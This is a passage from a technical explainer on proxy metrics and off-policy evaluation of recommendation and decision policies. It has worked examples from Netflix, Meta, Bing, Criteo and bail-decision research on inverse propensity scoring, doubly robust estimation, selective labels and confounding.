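| Launch at 14 days | 65 | 17 | 82 |
| No launch at 14 days | 35 | 883 | 918 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A company using the model would miss 35 good changes and launch about 17 that the longer test would not support, yet its decisions would match those from the longer test on 948 of 1,000 arms. A company that never launched anything would match on 900, so agreement is a poor measure of a proxy when launches are rare.

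None of the arms that Netflix would have launched using the model had a significant loss at 63 days, so the false launches were probably not very harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable in exchange for faster tests. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to find as many good changes as before, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This argument assumes that the extra tests require few resources, that the company has enough equally good ideas to test, and that the gains from different launches add up.

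The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. If the treatment group happens to contain keener members, both the 14-day and 63-day results will be too high. A fairer test would use the first 14 days of some members to predict the 63-day effect among others.

### Four levels of checks at Meta

Netflix asked only whether a proxy led to the same decisions. At Meta, Darmon and colleagues built *proxymate*, a software package that checks a proxy at four levels:

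| Level | Question | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with known outcomes resemble the whole population? | Compare their background variables |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome for individuals? | Compare predicted and actual outcomes |
| Estimate | Does it give the same overall answer within one setting? | Compare the signs of the two estimates |
| Domain | Does the relation hold across settings, such as experiments or periods? | Predict each setting from the others |

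The package suggests a correction for some failures. If the proxy is consistently too high, for example, the analyst can subtract the average error. But no adjustment will help if the proxy ranks individuals badly, and the analyst will need a different one.

Darmon and colleagues describe six applications. Teams used a proxy in four of them, including the nonpayment model, which tracked treatment effects well even though it predicted individual outcomes poorly. In the other two, every candidate failed. One of these was a measure of advertisement quality, and the checks stopped Meta from deploying a personalisation model trained on a biased proxy.

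The other failure concerned scams on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, and Meta wanted a cheaper way to estimate how common scams were. It considered a larger human review process and two classifiers based on language models. The human review agreed strongly with the experts on the accounts the experts had labelled.

But those accounts came from a review queue, which mostly contains accounts that someone or something has already flagged. Experts had judged 31.9% of them to be scams. After weighting the sample to look more like the whole platform, the estimate was 3.0%. With the same weighting, the best of the three candidates caught less than a third of the scams. (Meta altered these figures too, to protect confidential data.)

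Prediction-powered inference did not solve the problem. Applied to human review, it gave an estimate of 10.7%, because it assumes that the labelled accounts are a representative sample. Even the 3.0% is only a best guess, since the experts had seen few accounts of the kinds that make up most of the platform. *proxymate* checks representativity first because an analyst who started with the other levels would have measured the proxy's accuracy on an unrepresentative set of accounts.

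Only the domain level uses many past experiments. Darmon and colleagues consider its results unreliable with fewer than five settings, and they say the package establishes statistical agreement, not a causal mechanism. A proxy can pass all four levels because of how past changes happened to work.

### When the new experiment is unlike the old ones

Every method here assumes that the next experiment resembles past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues explicitly assume that the true effects in all experiments, including the new one, are independent draws from a single distribution. They found no strong evidence against this assumption in their 307 tests, but acknowledge that it doesn't suit every application.

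Pooling different classes of experiment can go badly wrong. Suppose that notification experiments change weekly visits a lot (a variance of 9) but have a slope of only 0.1 on long-term visits, while ranking experiments change weekly visits less (a variance of 1) with a slope of 0.8. With equal numbers of each, both centred on zero, the pooled slope is

(9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.17.

This is less than a quarter of the right value for ranking changes. The notification experiments dominate because they moved the proxy more, although they provide little information about ranking. Removing noise would not help, since these are already the true effects.

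Keeping the classes separate is the natural answer, but it leaves fewer experiments in each, and someone must decide what counts as a class. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought broad metrics could work across classes. To reconcile the two views, Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments by the mechanism they affect. If one team tries to make posts more relevant through ranking and another through notifications, their experiments may belong together. Classes also change over time, so an index learned from old notification experiments can become outdated as the notifications change.

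A team that pursues the proxy can create a new class of experiment, as in the workshop's example of sending a notification every seven days. Suppose that in past experiments each 1% rise in engagement at seven days came with a 0.5% rise at 60 days, because the changes had made the service more useful. The weekly notification raises seven-day engagement by 4%, so the forecast for 60 days is a 2% gain. But people may open the app only to clear the notification, and some may turn notifications off. The true effect at 60 days could then be zero or negative.

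Splitting users, subtracting noise and cross-validating the launch rule would not change that forecast, because they all reuse experiments that predate the weekly notification. Holding out whole experiments would not expose the error either, since those experiments would also predate it. To detect the error, the company would have to keep some of the new notification experiments running for 60 days.

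## Estimating a new policy's value from logged data

A company can keep a few notification experiments running for 60 days, but it may have thousands of policies to choose from. A ranking formula with ten adjustable weights and three settings for each has 59,049 versions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in Bing's advertising system. Engineers had to build each change in full before testing it, a test typically took a couple of months, and all the tests had to share the same traffic. Other policies are too risky to try at all, such as letting an untested algorithm choose drug doses for hospital patients.

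Off-policy estimators instead reuse records from the policy that was already running, called the logging policy. Each record must include the situation, the action, the outcome and the action's propensity, which is the logging policy's probability of choosing it.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Write x for the situation, a for the action and r for the reward, meaning the recorded outcome, such as a click. The logging policy chooses action a with probability π₀(a | x), and the new policy would choose it with probability π(a | x). If q(x, a) is the average reward for action a in situation x, the value of the new policy is

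V(π) = E_x [Σ_a π(a | x) q(x, a)].

The actions in the log came from π₀, so a plain average of the rewards gives the value of π₀. But multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) leaves V(π) unchanged:

V(π) = E_x [Σ_a π₀(a | x) × (π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) × q(x, a)].

This is an average over actions that π₀ chose, with each reward multiplied by a ratio of probabilities. An analyst can therefore estimate it from the log:

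V̂_IPS = (1/n) × Σ w_i r_i, where w_i = π(a_i | x_i) / π₀(a_i | x_i).

This method, inverse propensity scoring (IPS), is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. The analyst doesn't need to know why people click.

Suppose a website showed article A 900 times and article B 100 times, choosing at random with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A new policy would show each article half the time.

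| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| B | 100 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The clicks on A count for 90 × 0.5/0.9 = 50 and the clicks on B for 15 × 0.5/0.1 = 75, so the estimate is 125 / 1,000 = 0.125 clicks per view. The old policy got 0.105. With only two articles, the analyst could have got the same estimate by averaging the two click rates, 10% and 15%. The weights become useful when the policy depends on the situation and most situations occur only once.

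The estimate depends heavily on a few records. One more click on B would raise it by 0.005, nine times as much as one more click on A. The effective sample size measures how much precision the weighting costs:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 logged records are about as informative as 360 records collected under the new policy. If the new policy always showed B, the effective sample size would be only 100.

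This problem is much worse for rankings. There are about 9 billion ways to choose and order 5 products out of 100, so the new policy's exact list may almost never appear in the log. An analyst can weight each position separately, which leaves only 500 combinations of product and position. But this assumes that people's response to each item doesn't depend on the rest of the list, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi et al., 2026) points out.

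### Trading bias for variance

The simplest way to stop a few records from dominating is clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit c with c. With c = 2, the estimate in the example falls to (50 + 15 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.08. The clipped estimate is less noisy but too low, because it underweights actions the new policy takes much more often than the old one.

A click is worth at most 1, so this bias is at most 1 minus the average clipped weight. That average is 0.7 here, so the new policy's value lies between 0.08 and 0.38, ignoring chance error. Such a range is often too wide to be useful. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, looked for a value of c that would let the advertising company Criteo detect a 1% improvement. They found none, because the variance was low enough only with c below about 100 and the bound on the bias was low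 enough only with c above 10²³.

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂_SN = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i.

The weights average 1 in expectation, but not in every log. Suppose the website had by chance shown B 120 times and A 880 times, with the same click rates. IPS would give 0.139, because it would treat the extra views of B as if they were evidence about the new policy. Self-normalisation would give 0.128, but it introduces a slight bias that shrinks as the log grows.

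Combining the two methods gives 80 / 700 = 0.114 in the original example. This assumes that the clipped part of the log performs like the rest. Bottou and colleagues warn that normalising gives wrong answers when the logging policy has rarely tried some actions, and they prefer to report the range. Gilotte and colleagues prefer an estimate that might be wrong to a range too wide to base any decision on.

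The direct method doesn't use weights. The analyst fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of each action, then averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take:

V̂_DM = (1/n) × Σ_i Σ_a π(a | x_i) q̂(x_i, a).

The direct method has low variance, but any systematic error in the model biases the estimate, and more data may not remove that bias. If the model predicts click rates of 10% for A and 12% for B, it gives an estimate of 0.11.

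The doubly robust estimator adds a correction for the model's errors:

V̂_DR = V̂_DM + (1/n) × Σ w_i (r_i − q̂(x_i, a_i)).

The model predicted 12 clicks on B, but there were 15. The three extra clicks, each with a weight of 5, add 15 / 1,000 = 0.015, which brings the estimate back to 0.125. If the propensities are right, this correction cancels the model's error on average, however bad the model is. Wrong propensities don't bias the estimate if the model is right, because its errors then average zero. Prediction-powered inference corrects a surrogate index in much the same way.

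| Estimator | Estimate in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.125 | A few records can dominate |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.080 | Too low for actions the old policy rarely took |
| Clipped and normalised | 0.114 | Assumes the clipped part resembles the rest |
| Direct method | 0.110 | As wrong as its model |
| Doubly robust | 0.125 | Large weights still multiply the noise |

The doubly robust estimator is not always the most accurate. Gilotte and colleagues note that only about one in a thousand display advertisements gets a click. Even a perfect model can't predict which ones will be clicked, so its errors are nearly as noisy as the clicks, and the correction is about as noisy as IPS.

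In an unreviewed working paper, *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, Li (2026) found that either the direct method or the doubly robust estimator can be more accurate. The simulated task was to choose a software tool for an office request. In one setting, the average error was 0.014 for the direct method and 0.027 for the doubly robust estimator. When conditions shifted, the direct method's error was 0.095 and the doubly robust estimator's was 0.023, presumably because the shift gave the model systematic errors that the doubly robust estimator's correction could remove.

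### Randomising Bing's advertisements

Bing placed some advertisements above the search results, where people were more likely to notice them, and others at the side. To appear at the top, an advertisement needed a score above a minimum called the reserve. Bottou and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if Bing raised or lowered all the reserves by some percentage.

On each page, Bing multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The team collected 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of higher reserves, they gave more weight to pages with high multipliers. Each page's weight was the probability density of its multiplier under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one.

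The team checked the estimates against a second live group of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The estimated numbers of top advertisements and clicks per page, and the estimated revenue per page, closely matched the group's actual figures. Randomising the reserves slightly increased the number of top advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The team could also use the same log to estimate the effects of changes that nobody had thought of when collecting it, such as making the reserves depend on the search.

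Bottou and colleagues reported two confidence intervals, one for chance error and one for the bias that clipping might cause. If the interval for chance error is wide, the team needs more records of the same kind. A wide interval for clipping bias means the old policy rarely tried what the new one would do, so the team needs to randomise more widely.

They also avoided extreme weights by using the probability of the page instead of the probability of the multiplier. This works because different reserves often produce the same page, and people respond only to the page. If the old policy would produce a page 22% of the time and the new one 34% of the time, the page's weight is 34/22, or about 1.5. This let them evaluate a much wider range of reserves from the same data. The method didn't work for revenue without further adjustment, because the scores also affected what advertisers paid.

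These estimates cover only users' immediate response. Bing randomised individual page views without regard to who was searching, so the log doesn't show how someone would react to months of extra advertisements. Google's studies of ads blindness suggest that this reaction can matter more than the immediate response.

### Learning a policy from the log

An analyst who can estimate the value of any policy can also search for the policy with the highest estimate. The winner's curse is worse in this search because some estimates are much noisier than others. The search tends to pick policies that favour rarely taken actions, since a few lucky clicks there can produce a very high estimate.

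Swaminathan and Joachims proposed a remedy in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015). They subtract a penalty for noise, so that for rewards the search maximises

V̂(π) − λ × √(S²(π) / n),

where V̂ is the clipped IPS estimate, S² is the variance of the weighted rewards, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the two-article example, without clipping and with λ = 1.5, three policies compare as follows:

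| Policy | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep showing B 10% of the time | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Show B half the time | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.095 |
| Always show B | 0.150 | 0.038 | 0.092 |

Always showing B has the highest estimate, but that estimate is based on 15 clicks, so the penalised search chooses the even split. With a larger log, the standard errors would shrink and the search would switch to always showing B.

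The penalty comes from a bound on how far the estimate can mislead. As *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) summarises it, ignoring constants, the true loss is with high probability no more than the estimated loss plus

√(S² × C / n) + C / n,

where C measures how complex the set of candidate policies is. Searching a richer set gives luck more chances, so the bound is looser. Swaminathan and Joachims built the penalty into an algorithm called POEM, which adjusts the parameters of a policy that gives every action a probability proportional to the exponential of a score. The penalty guards against chance error in the log, but if the reward is clicks, POEM still learns to get clicks.

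### Comparisons with live results

Testing an off-policy estimator requires knowing the new policy's true value, so someone has to run that policy. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that ran two recommendation policies side by side for seven days in November 2019. One policy chose items uniformly at random and got clicks on 0.35% of views. The other, Thompson sampling, favoured items that had done well so far while still trying others, and got clicks on 0.50%.

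The researchers used records from Thompson sampling to estimate the click rate of the random policy, then compared the estimate with the rate that the random policy had achieved. They repeated this on 200 resampled logs. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for recommendations from the full range of items.

| Estimator | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
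| IPS | 0.190 | 0.049 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.164 | 0.051 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 0.077 | 0.032 |

With 10,000 records, the typical error of IPS was larger than the 0.15-point difference between the two policies. Using thirty times as many records cut that error by about three quarters but did not reduce the error of the direct method. When men's and women's items were evaluated separately, the direct method was the most accurate with the small log, and shrunken weights were the most accurate with the large one.

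A company with only a log would have trouble using this result, because it cannot tell which estimator is closest to the truth. Shrinking the weights also requires choosing by how much. An automatic procedure chose a setting with an error of 0.032 points, while the best setting tested had an error of 0.025.

Gilotte and colleagues tested whether the estimates lead to good decisions. They took 39 of Criteo's past A/B tests, covering a few hundred billion recommendations, and used only the control group's records to estimate how many more clicks the new policy would get. They compared each estimate with the result of the live test. They left out unclipped IPS because its confidence intervals were always too wide to show which policy was better.

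| Estimator | Correlation with live result | Predicted gains that were real | Real gains missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped at 100 | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Clipped and normalised overall | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Normalised within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Normalised for each display | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Clipping alone was useless because it nearly always underestimated the new policy. Normalising helped, and normalising within groups of similar displays helped more. Gilotte and colleagues explain why with an example in which registered customers make up 10% of the total and bring in 10 units each, while the rest bring in 1. A new policy raises the amount each registered customer brings in to 12, which raises the overall average from 1.9 to 2.1. But because the new policy changes more for registered customers, clipping removes 30% of their weight and none of anyone else's. Normalising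 across all customers then gives registered customers too little weight and produces an estimate of 1.8, below the old policy's 1.9. Normalising each group separately restores the right proportions.

The best estimator was accurate enough for choosing which policies to test, but not which to launch. Nearly half of the gains it predicted were not real, though it missed only about one real gain in six. Gilotte and colleagues consider a missed gain much more serious than a false positive, because a false positive only wastes one A/B test. The comparison used 39 tests, so the differences between the better estimators are uncertain.

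Newer work, including *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) and *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026), applies the same weighting to live tests. Suppose two policies would show the same item on 90% of requests. The choice of policy makes no difference to those requests, but their random variation still adds noise to an ordinary A/B test. An analyst who pools both groups can give those requests a weight of (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 and compare the policies only where they would show different items. If clicks are rare and about equally common on all requests, this gives the same precision with roughly a tenth of the traffic.

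### Adding short-term proxies to estimate long-term outcomes

If the log is old enough to include long-term outcomes, an analyst can apply IPS to them directly. This does not assume surrogacy, but long-term outcomes are noisy and large weights multiply the noise. A surrogate index is more precise but misses any effect that bypasses the proxies. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches.

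They split the expected long-term reward into a part that depends on the short-term outcomes s and a part that also depends on the action:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s).

For the first part, they weight each record by the probability of its short-term outcome under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, much as Bottou and colleagues weighted by the page instead of the reserve. In the two-article example, the chance of a click is 0.105 under the old policy and 0.125 under the new one. A record with a click is therefore weighted by 0.125 / 0.105 = 1.19, and one without a click by 0.875 / 0.895 = 0.98. Because these weights are close to 1, the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 996 instead of 360.

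These weights treat a click on A and a click on B as equally good news. If B is clickbait, people who click on it may be less likely to stay. A model ĥ has to supply that difference, and the full estimator is

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [w(x_i, s_i) × (r_i − ĥ(x_i, a_i, s_i)) + ĥ(x_i, π)],

where w(x, s) is the new weight and ĥ(x, π) is the model's average prediction under the new policy.

The estimator is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if ĥ correctly predicts the difference in long-term reward between any two actions that led to the same short-term outcome. ĥ can be wrong about the level of retention as long as it gets these differences right. Ordinary IPS with known propensities needs neither condition. The analyst also has to estimate the new weights and, as with a surrogate index, assume that the logged data are comparable to the present. A change of season could break that assumption, because people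 may want different music in winter.

Saito and colleagues tested the method on a music streaming service in May 2023. About four million users each got one of three recommendation policies for three weeks. The short-term proxies were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes after one week, and the long-term outcome was streams in week three. They estimated the three-week results for each new policy using a log from an earlier policy and data from the first week of the experiment.

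The new method was the most accurate for all three policies, but not by much. The doubly robust estimator's mean squared error was 9% to 15% higher, so its typical error was only 4% to 7% larger. The surrogate index was slightly more accurate than IPS and slightly less accurate than the doubly robust estimator. Three weeks is also short compared with the six months platforms often care about.

Over six months, a user gets many recommendations, and each may depend on her response to earlier ones. The weights for a sequence of decisions multiply, so ten decisions with a weight of 5 each produce a weight of nearly 10 million. For such sequences, *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) combines a short run of the new policy with complete histories from an old one. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) also allows the new policy to take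 actions missing from the old histories, so the method has to predict their long-term results from the short run.

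## Where estimates from logged data fail

The estimators in the previous section require that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take. They also require that the analyst know the old policy's true propensities, or have a record of everything that influenced both its choices and the outcomes. If either condition fails, two different worlds can produce the same log, and no formula applied to that log can show which is real.

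*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves this with two small examples. Both assume an unlimited log, so more records of the same kind would not help.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the old policy always takes action 0.

| | Outcome of action 0 | Outcome of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
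| World A | 0 | 0 |
| World B | 0 | 1 |

In both worlds, every record in the log is "action 0, outcome 0". A policy that always takes action 1 is worth 0 in World A and 1 in World B. An estimator uses only the log, so it gives the same estimate in both worlds, and that estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The direct method would still produce a number for action 1, but the number would come entirely from the model's assumptions.

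In the other example, both actions appear in the log. A decision-maker flips a fair coin Z and takes action A = Z. The log contains the action and the outcome Y, but not the result of the coin flip.

| | Records in the log | Average outcome if everyone gets action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| World C, where Y = A | Half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | 1 |
| World D, where Y = Z | Half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | 1/2 |

Suppose a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look strong, and those patients recover while the others don't. The records would be the same whether the drug cured the treated patients or they would have recovered without it.

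Each action makes up half of the log, so an analyst who checked for missing support would find none. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) would give each record with action 1 a weight of 2 and estimate that always taking action 1 has a value of 1. The true value is 1 in World C but 0.5 in World D.

If the coin were recorded, the analyst would see that nobody with Z = 0 ever got action 1, which is missing support again. The analyst still couldn't tell what action 1 does for those people without data from giving it to them at least occasionally.

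When software makes the decisions, engineers can rule out hidden confounders by having it choose partly at random and recording the probability of each choice, but people rarely make decisions at random with known probabilities.

### Bail decisions and selective labels

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined whether an algorithm could make better decisions than judges, but the data showed crimes only by defendants whom judges had released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judges' decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, or label. The microlender with no repayment records for refused applicants had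 the same problem.

Judges also see things that the data omit, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical recorded data, and a judge jails the 40 who seem most agitated. If agitation predicts trouble, the 60 released are safer than the 40 would have been. An algorithm trained on those 60 will underestimate the risk of releasing all 100.

Kleinberg and colleagues made use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, and that courts assign cases to them more or less at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* turns such differences into a test called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases:

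| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm jails 10 more | 80 | 11 |

The algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and jails the 10 it considers riskiest. Seven of those 10 had missed court, so 11 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 14 of the 80 the strict judge released. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the algorithm only jails people whose behaviour after release is on record.

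This solution addresses a narrower question than the original one. It tests a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, so the result still benefits from whatever the judge noticed about the first 10 people jailed. The method also cannot test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. An algorithm that ranks everyone by risk would release some people judges had jailed, so these figures depend on assumptions about what those people would have done if released.

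The details judges notice may also be less useful than they seem. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges seemed to respond to noise as if it were informative. Information missing from the log would not bias the comparison if it were only noise, but we cannot tell from the log alone how much of it is noise.

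Comparing judges doesn't help with defendants whom every judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using agreement among experts to fill in labels for such cases. This is reasonable if the experts agree because of their expertise, but if they share a mistake, the algorithm will learn it too.

### When the old policy never varies

Missing support is common even when software makes all the decisions. Large platforms often show each user the highest-scoring list with no randomness, because trying random lists is inefficient and risky when there are so many items. Tanaka and colleagues prove that IPS then leaves out the entire value of every list the old policy never showed.

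In one example, three items have six possible orders. The old policy always shows the same order, which the new policy would show 10% of the time. If all six orders were equally good, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) would estimate the new policy's value at a tenth of what it really is.

Tanaka and colleagues' remedy uses the randomness in people's clicks. Even when the list is fixed, some users click the first item and others click the third. To estimate purchases, the analyst can weight each purchase by the item's click probability under the new policy divided by its click probability under the old one. In the example, the third item's click probability rises from 0.2 to 0.48, so each purchase of it counts 2.4 times.

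The estimate is unbiased if every item that people might click under the new policy also had some chance of a click under the old one, and if what people do after clicking doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The click probabilities must also be right, or at least wrong by the same proportion under both policies. An analyst can measure click rates for the old list, but needs a model to predict them for lists nobody has seen. The method replaces an assumption about purchases with one about clicks. If clicks were the outcome of interest, the result would be little more than the click model's prediction.

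### Variables missing at deployment

Sometimes the log contains a confounder that the new policy isn't allowed to use. For example, a hospital's records might include patients' socioeconomic circumstances, but the law or the hospital may forbid a decision tool from using them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. Deleting the variable from the log as well can reverse the conclusion.

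Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and the new tool will not know which ones:

| Patients | Share treated by doctors | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 70% |

Treatment raises recovery by 20 percentage points in both severity groups, so treating everyone would give 65% recovery and treating nobody would give 45%. If the analyst deletes severity from the log, treatment appears harmful because doctors mostly treated the severe cases. In the log, 50% of treated patients recovered, compared with 60% of untreated patients.

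The solution is to keep severity in the propensities even though the new policy cannot use it. Of 1,000 patients, doctors treated 400 severe cases, of whom 160 recovered, and 100 mild cases, of whom 90 recovered. The weights for a policy of treating everyone are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, so the estimate is

(160 × 1.25 + 90 × 5) / 1,000 = 65%.

Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to sequences of decisions, using a doubly robust estimator. In simulations with 8,000 logged sequences of five decisions, deleting the confounders led to worse policies as confounding increased. The 95% confidence intervals also contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

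In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, however, the correction made little difference. The larger loss came from not knowing a patient's disease subtype at the time of treatment, which reweighting old records cannot fix. Kim and colleagues propose a test for deciding which missing variables are worth collecting. Even when collecting the subtype was free, the test selected it in only 59% of repetitions.

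### Why long sequences are so difficult

A large log can often compensate for uneven weights when there is only one decision, but the weights multiply over a series of decisions, so the log soon becomes useless as the series gets longer.

The weights average 1, so their variance is their second moment, E[w²], minus 1. A log of n records is worth roughly n / E[w²] records collected under the new policy. If each decision multiplies the second moment by m, then after T decisions

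E[w²] = m^T.

Take an AI agent that chooses between two tools at random, and a new version that chooses the first tool 85% of the time. For one decision, the second moment is about (0.85² + 0.15²) / 0.5 = 1.5. With a million logged runs, the results are:

| Decisions per run | Second moment of the weights | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 667,000 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 132,000 |
| 10 | 58 | 17,000 |
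| 20 | 3,325 | 300 |
| 40 | 11 million | Less than 1 |

After 20 decisions, a million logged runs give about as much information as 300 runs of the new version. The log may also be missing the runs that matter most. The new version would use the first tool all 20 times in about 4% of runs, but the old version does so about once in a million runs, so each such run has a weight of about 40,600. There is a 39% chance that a log of a million runs contains none of them, and the analyst would have no warning that they were missing.

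Estimates from logged data get worse as the new policy differs more from the old one. Kim and colleagues' bound on how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one has a term that grows like 1/η^T, where η is the smallest probability the old policy gave to any action and T is the number of decisions. If η is 0.1 and T is 5, 1/η^T is 100,000.

An agent fixing a software bug may take dozens of steps, and often nobody knows whether it has succeeded until the end. Estimating a reward that arrives after three steps requires only the first three weights, but estimating a final pass or fail requires all of them. Li warns against trying to avoid using all the weights by copying the final result onto every step and evaluating each step separately. If a new agent opens a different file first, it will face different choices afterwards, so the old agent's later steps no longer show what would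 happen.

Writing a long text involves even more decisions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. If a slight change in style raises the second moment by 1% per token, the second moment grows by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, over a 1,000-token answer.

The growth is much slower if different runs pass through the same situations, because an analyst can then pool what happened in each situation instead of reweighting entire runs. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the number of runs needed to learn a nearly optimal policy when the learner can explore. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

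S × A × H³ / ε²,

where S is the number of possible situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and ε the acceptable shortfall. Doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many runs, which is manageable.

Pooling logged data from similar situations helps when a few measurements describe everything relevant about a situation. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, which almost never repeats exactly. An analyst would need a model to decide which texts are similar enough to pool, and errors in that model would bias the estimate. Developers can instead generate new answers and score them, which avoids reweighting the logged data but requires a good scoring method.

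### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Even when the log cannot determine a policy's value, it may still put bounds on it. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and the new policy would take unsupported actions on 20% of requests. The analyst estimates that the other 80% contribute 0.45 to the policy's value. The remaining 20% contribute between 0 and 0.2, so the total is between 0.45 and 0.65, ignoring chance error.

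A range this wide can still be enough to make a decision. If the old policy is worth 0.40, the new one is better no matter what happens on the unsupported requests, but if the old policy is worth 0.50, the analyst needs more evidence.

Bounds become much less useful over long sequences. If 20% of choices are unsupported at each of 20 steps, 99% of runs will include at least one unsupported choice, and the bounds on an outcome scored from 0 to 1 will be 0.99 apart.

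Sometimes an analyst can compare two policies without knowing the value of either. Li shows that unsupported actions cancel out when both policies would take them in the same situations. If two office assistants would both use an untested tool on the same requests, the analyst only has to compare them on the other requests. Li used this to build new policies for five simulated datasets with missing support, and each time could identify the difference in value between the new policy and the old one. But Li's deliberately conservative confidence intervals were too wide to confirm that the new policies were better.

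The usual way to handle hidden confounders is sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an algorithm would jail 100 people whom judges released and release 100 whom judges jailed. In the first group, 40 people missed court. Among released defendants whose recorded characteristics resemble the second group's, 15% missed court.

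| How much riskier the jailed group is than it looks on paper | Expected to miss court | Change from the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No riskier | 15 | 25 fewer |
| Twice as risky | 30 | 10 fewer |
| 2.7 times as risky | 40 | None |
| Four times as risky | 60 | 20 more |

The algorithm's advantage disappears if the jailed group was about 2.7 times as risky as it looked. The records cannot show the true figure, so someone has to judge whether 2.7 is plausible. The known outcomes of people whom only the lenient judges released provide some evidence.

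Extra variables can narrow the possibilities further. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) give the example of driving records that omit road and weather conditions. Drivers brake and crash more on icy roads, so braking could appear to cause crashes. A noisy measure of the missing condition, such as the temperature at a nearby weather station, might help separate the effect of braking from the effect of ice.

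In bail cases, an analyst could also use the random assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, if a judge's leniency affects a defendant's behaviour only through the release decision. Liao and colleagues combine such variables from several datasets to estimate a policy's value in a new environment. Their method replaces the assumption of no hidden confounders with assumptions about how these variables relate to the confounders. Those assumptions may be more believable, but they still need justification from outside the data.

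### Staying close to the log

A company can also avoid unsupported actions by allowing only policies that resemble the old one. In the Alzheimer's simulator, Kim and colleagues mixed every candidate policy in equal parts with the old policy's average treatment rates, which kept the weights bounded. A more flexible approach, called pessimism, is to choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its value. POEM does something similar by penalising noisy estimates.

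A team needs more caution when it searches for the best policy than when it evaluates one chosen in advance. Yu points out that an optimised policy may take actions or reach situations that the log does not cover, even if the estimates are correct for everything it does cover.

The price of caution is that the company may never discover something better. In another of Yu's examples, action 0 is always worth 1/2, and action 1 is worth 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The log again contains only action 0. If a policy takes action 1 with probability p, its loss compared with the best action is

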